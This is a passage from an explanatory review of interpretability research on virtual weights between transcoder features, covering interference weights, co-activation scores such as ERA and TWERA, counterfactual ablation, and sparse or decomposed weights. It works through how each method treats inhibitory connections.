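*z*(6, 9) + *z*(7, 8) = *z*(6, 8) + *z*(7, 9)

The feature would have to fire for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature would also fire for a sum of 14 or 16.

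To test their account, the researchers reversed the sign of chosen features' activations. Reversing the features for the 6 suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the estimates of size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the 9 produced 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so we shouldn't read too much into the exact digits.

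They then took all 10,000 prompts of the form *a* + *b*, with both numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the prompts. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, this left 2,931 features. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 received input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

Arithmetic suits this approach because researchers can test a feature on every problem in the domain, so a 100 by 100 grid of activations describes the feature completely within that domain. Samples of ordinary text were less reliable, and the team had wrongly concluded from them that a lookup feature for 6 + 9 was a feature of sums ending in 5.

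The restriction also removes most pairs of unrelated features. The 10 million features in the small model's largest transcoder form about 50 trillion pairs, while the 2,931 addition features form about 4.3 million.

The rule selects features individually rather than in pairs, so the graph still shows inhibition. Suppose a feature for sums near 90 always turns off a feature for sums near 20. The two are never active on the same prompt, but each is active on many addition prompts, so both stay in the graph, along with the negative weight between them.

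### Large weights with no function

Virtual weights were much harder to interpret without the restriction. The researchers examined a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games, and found that many of its largest weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. They attribute this to **interference weights**, which exist only because millions of features are in superposition in the residual stream. Superposition gives almost every pair of features some weight between them, whether or not that weight is useful.

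Three features in two dimensions are enough to produce such weights. Suppose a network only has to copy each of three inputs to its own output, and it stores them as directions 120 degrees apart. Each input then has a weight of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to the other two. Someone reading these weights would conclude that the three features inhibit one another, although the task doesn't require it. The negative weights cause no error when only one input is active, because the ReLU sets the other outputs to zero. But when two inputs are both 1, their outputs are each 0.5 instead of 1.

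In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues studied larger networks of this kind. Their first one squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions and copied them out again. The real weights were then easy to recognise by their size, which isn't the case in language models. They therefore trained a second network to imitate

*y* = ReLU(*Ax* − 0.1)

where *A* is a table of mostly zero weights between 128 inputs and 128 outputs. The network had to pass everything through 16 dimensions, and its real and interference weights overlapped in size.

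They considered two definitions of interference. One is the difference between a weight's actual value and its ideal value. Under the other, a weight counts as real rather than interference only if removing it makes the loss worse. Both take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, so they compared simpler scores, including the size of the weight and how often the two features are active together. The results looked more promising when they measured how much the selected weights helped the network instead of how many of those weights were real.

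In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the second toy network and found that two other methods did far better than all the low-compute scores. One resembles integrated gradients but averages gradients at random rather than fixed points between a baseline and the actual value. The other trains a score for every weight so that keeping only the top-scoring weights, however many are kept, leaves the loss as low as possible. With the best choice of weights, the network did better than with all of them, because the removed weights had been hurting its performance.

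Neither comparison tests whether a method can find real inhibition, because every weight in the table *A* is zero or positive. An appendix by Olah and colleagues suggests why adding inhibition would make the problem harder. They trained a network on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets were never active together. Some weights between the sets were very large and negative, although the task didn't require any connection between them. So when two features are never active together, a large negative weight between them may be inhibition that prevents it, or it may be interference.

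### Scoring weights by how often features meet

For language models, Ameisen and colleagues tried to remove interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. They call the simpler version **expected residual attribution**, or ERA:

ERA = E[*a*ₛ × 1(*a*ₜ > 0)] × V

E stands for the average over a large sample of text, and 1(*a*ₜ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The result is the average contribution that *s* makes along the residual stream, counting only the tokens where *t* is on. Because weak activations often have unrelated causes, they also defined a target-weighted version, or TWERA, that gives more weight to strong ones:

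TWERA = (E[*a*ₛ × *a*ₜ] ÷ E[*a*ₜ]) × V

Ranking by TWERA made the game feature's connections much easier to understand. A feature for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, and many unrelated ones disappeared.

Now consider a target with one excitatory and one inhibitory input:

T = ReLU(3A − 3B − 1)

Suppose each input is 0 or 1 and the sample has 200 contexts. A is on in 100 of them, and B is on in 90 of those 100 and nowhere else. T fires only in the 10 contexts where A is on without B, with an activation of 3 − 1 = 2. Despite the large weight from A, predicting that T fires whenever A is on would be wrong in 90 of the 100 contexts where A is on. Knowing whether B is on as well is enough to predict correctly every time.

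For A, the two scores are

- ERA = (10 ÷ 200) × 3 = 0.15
- TWERA = 1 × 3 = 3

A's TWERA is the same as it would be without B. Its ERA is ten times lower than it would be without B, but it would be just as low if A were on in 10 contexts instead of 100. So you can't tell from either score that something usually cancels A's effect.

B scores zero on both measures because it is never on when T fires. An inhibitor that only weakens its target gets a score larger in magnitude than one that silences it. If the weight from B were −1.5 instead of −3, T would still fire at 0.5 when both inputs are on, and B would get an ERA of about −0.68 and a TWERA of about −1.04.

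Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering by co-occurrence misses such weights, and that TWERA handles inhibition poorly. The same problem affects their measurement of interference in the 18-layer model. They took 1,000 features and checked which of their connections joined features that were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share joined features that were never active together, which suggests interference. Many large negative weights did too, but a strong negative weight may itself be what prevents the two features from being active together.

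TWERA also promotes some connections with tiny virtual weights, so it does more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the scores can differ greatly from the weights and depend on the text used to compute them. In the worked example, a sample that missed the 10 contexts without B would give A an ERA of zero too.

### Comparing the target with and without its inhibitor

One remedy is to look only at contexts where the excitatory input is present. When A is on, T averages 2 without B and 0 with B, so the inhibition is obvious. An interference weight from a feature that never occurs with A would be excluded, because there would be nothing to compare.

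But the researcher has to know that A is the relevant excitatory input. Testing every combination of target, excitatory input and possible inhibitor would mean working with triples of features instead of pairs, which is infeasible with millions of features. The comparison can also make B look like an inhibitor when the inhibition actually comes from another feature that always appears with B. Using this method to score all of a model's weights remains a proposal.

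Another remedy is to calculate what T would have done without B. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, have tried this at Anthropic. For a weight *w* from a source with activation *s*, they compute

Δf = f(*z*) − f(*z* − *sw*)

where *z* is the target's pre-activation and f is its activation function. The formula takes away the source's contribution and passes what is left through the activation function again. When A and B are both on, *z* = −1 and T is off. Without B's contribution of −3, *z* would be 2 and T would be on, so Δf = 0 − 2 = −2.

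We can compare this with the co-activation scores by adding an input C that also has a weight of −3 but is on only when A is off. T would be off in those contexts even without C. The table gives averages over the 200 contexts.

| Input | Weight | ERA | TWERA | Average Δf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.15 | 3 | +0.1 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| C | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column separates B from C. It also shows that B changes T more than A does, since removing B matters in 90 contexts and removing A in 10.

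The method still removes one weight at a time, so if two inhibitors can each keep T off alone, both score zero. A search for features one ablation away from being active would also miss them.

### Virtual weights in a one-layer transformer

Turner and colleagues used this calculation in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output tokens. They then measured the weights' effectiveness and helpfulness. A weight's effectiveness is roughly how much the model's predictions change without it, and its helpfulness is how much worse the predictions get.

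The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths usually outweigh it, so its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the token's most effective weights. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moved plausible endings to the top, such as the "E" that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

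Inhibition was important for a feature that fires strongly on line breaks, mainly in computer code. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but position also reached the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant amount. The positive weights alone therefore made the feature look more sensitive to a token's position than it was.

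The weights from whitespace tokens explained more. The feature received about the same excitation from attention on line breaks as on other whitespace, but whitespace tokens had strong negative weights, so more excitation was needed to activate the feature. Comparing the two kinds of token at similar levels of excitation is a small, manual version of the conditioning remedy. These negative weights had ranked among the most important by effectiveness, although the feature is mostly off when they act.

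Negative weights accounted for about 31% of the total effectiveness in the model. Co-activation scores would capture at least some of this, because weights that lead to output tokens are generally more effective, and an output token has no threshold that could hide an inhibitory contribution.

Effectiveness squares the change in the output, so it doesn't record whether a weight raised or lowered the output. *What is Missing?* (2026), which studies neurons that respond to the absence of a concept, criticises many attribution methods for discarding the sign. The loss is less serious here, because the weight itself still has a sign.

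Turner and colleagues say that effectiveness and expected attribution give quite similar results, and advise readers not to make much of the change. But for weights into features, the version of expected attribution they compared already used the counterfactual calculation, so the similarity does not show that the original ERA would have found the same inhibition.

The researchers hoped to remove the interference and interpret what remained. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, which implies that there are more helpful weights than parameters in the original transformer. The researchers conclude that a better choice of features would help more than a better score. They also say that their measures do not scale well to frontier models, where substitutes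 that need less compute, such as ERA and TWERA, may still be needed.

### Reading the weights directly

Reading every weight would avoid the co-activation problem, since B's weight is −3 whether or not T ever fires. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does this for an ordinary dense model, charting every channel its weights permit, without using any prompts. Such a map would include B but also C, because the weights don't show which inputs occur together.

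The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues have far fewer connections to examine, and a negative weight that remains after training probably has an effect. But this option exists only for small models trained to be sparse from the start.

Drori (2025), in *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, applied the same idea to the weights between features. He trained transcoders for Pythia-70M together with a mask that switches each virtual weight on or off. The training rewards removing many weights while still reproducing the model's activations. This should preserve the weight from B, which is a real veto, because without it T would wrongly fire in 90 contexts. The mask could remove the weight from C without making that reproduction worse.

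The results were preliminary. In the run that Drori examined most closely, features typically had about 100 connections, many of which looked interpretable. But a large share of the features never activated, and he doubted that the method revealed much more than the largest weights of an ordinary transcoder would.

Memory is another obstacle, because the mask needs an entry for every pair of features. Drori's two fixes are so far only proposals. One would use co-occurrence to choose about 1,000 candidate connections per feature, but this would again miss inhibitors. The other would calculate weights only for the targets with the highest pre-activations, which would be safer if it included targets just below their threshold, such as T at −1.

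*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits a model's weight matrices into simple components that add up to the original matrices, instead of first training a dictionary of features. For each token, a second network estimates which components are necessary. Training then removes many combinations of the supposedly unnecessary components, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible, and penalises any change.

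Testing any combination of removals matters when B vetoes A's effect on T. Suppose A and B are both on and each connection to T is a separate component. Removing both connections leaves T off, so neither would seem necessary if they were only removed together. Removing only B's connection turns T on, so the method has to keep that connection to pass the stricter test. A's connection can go, since T stays off without it. The method would therefore identify the veto as the necessary part, even though T is off and B and T are never active together.

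The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This model is more than 20 times the size of the transformer that Turner and colleagues studied, but still tiny compared with current language models. Many of the components were interpretable, and the researchers could edit the ones involved in predicting emoticons to change the model's behaviour as they expected.
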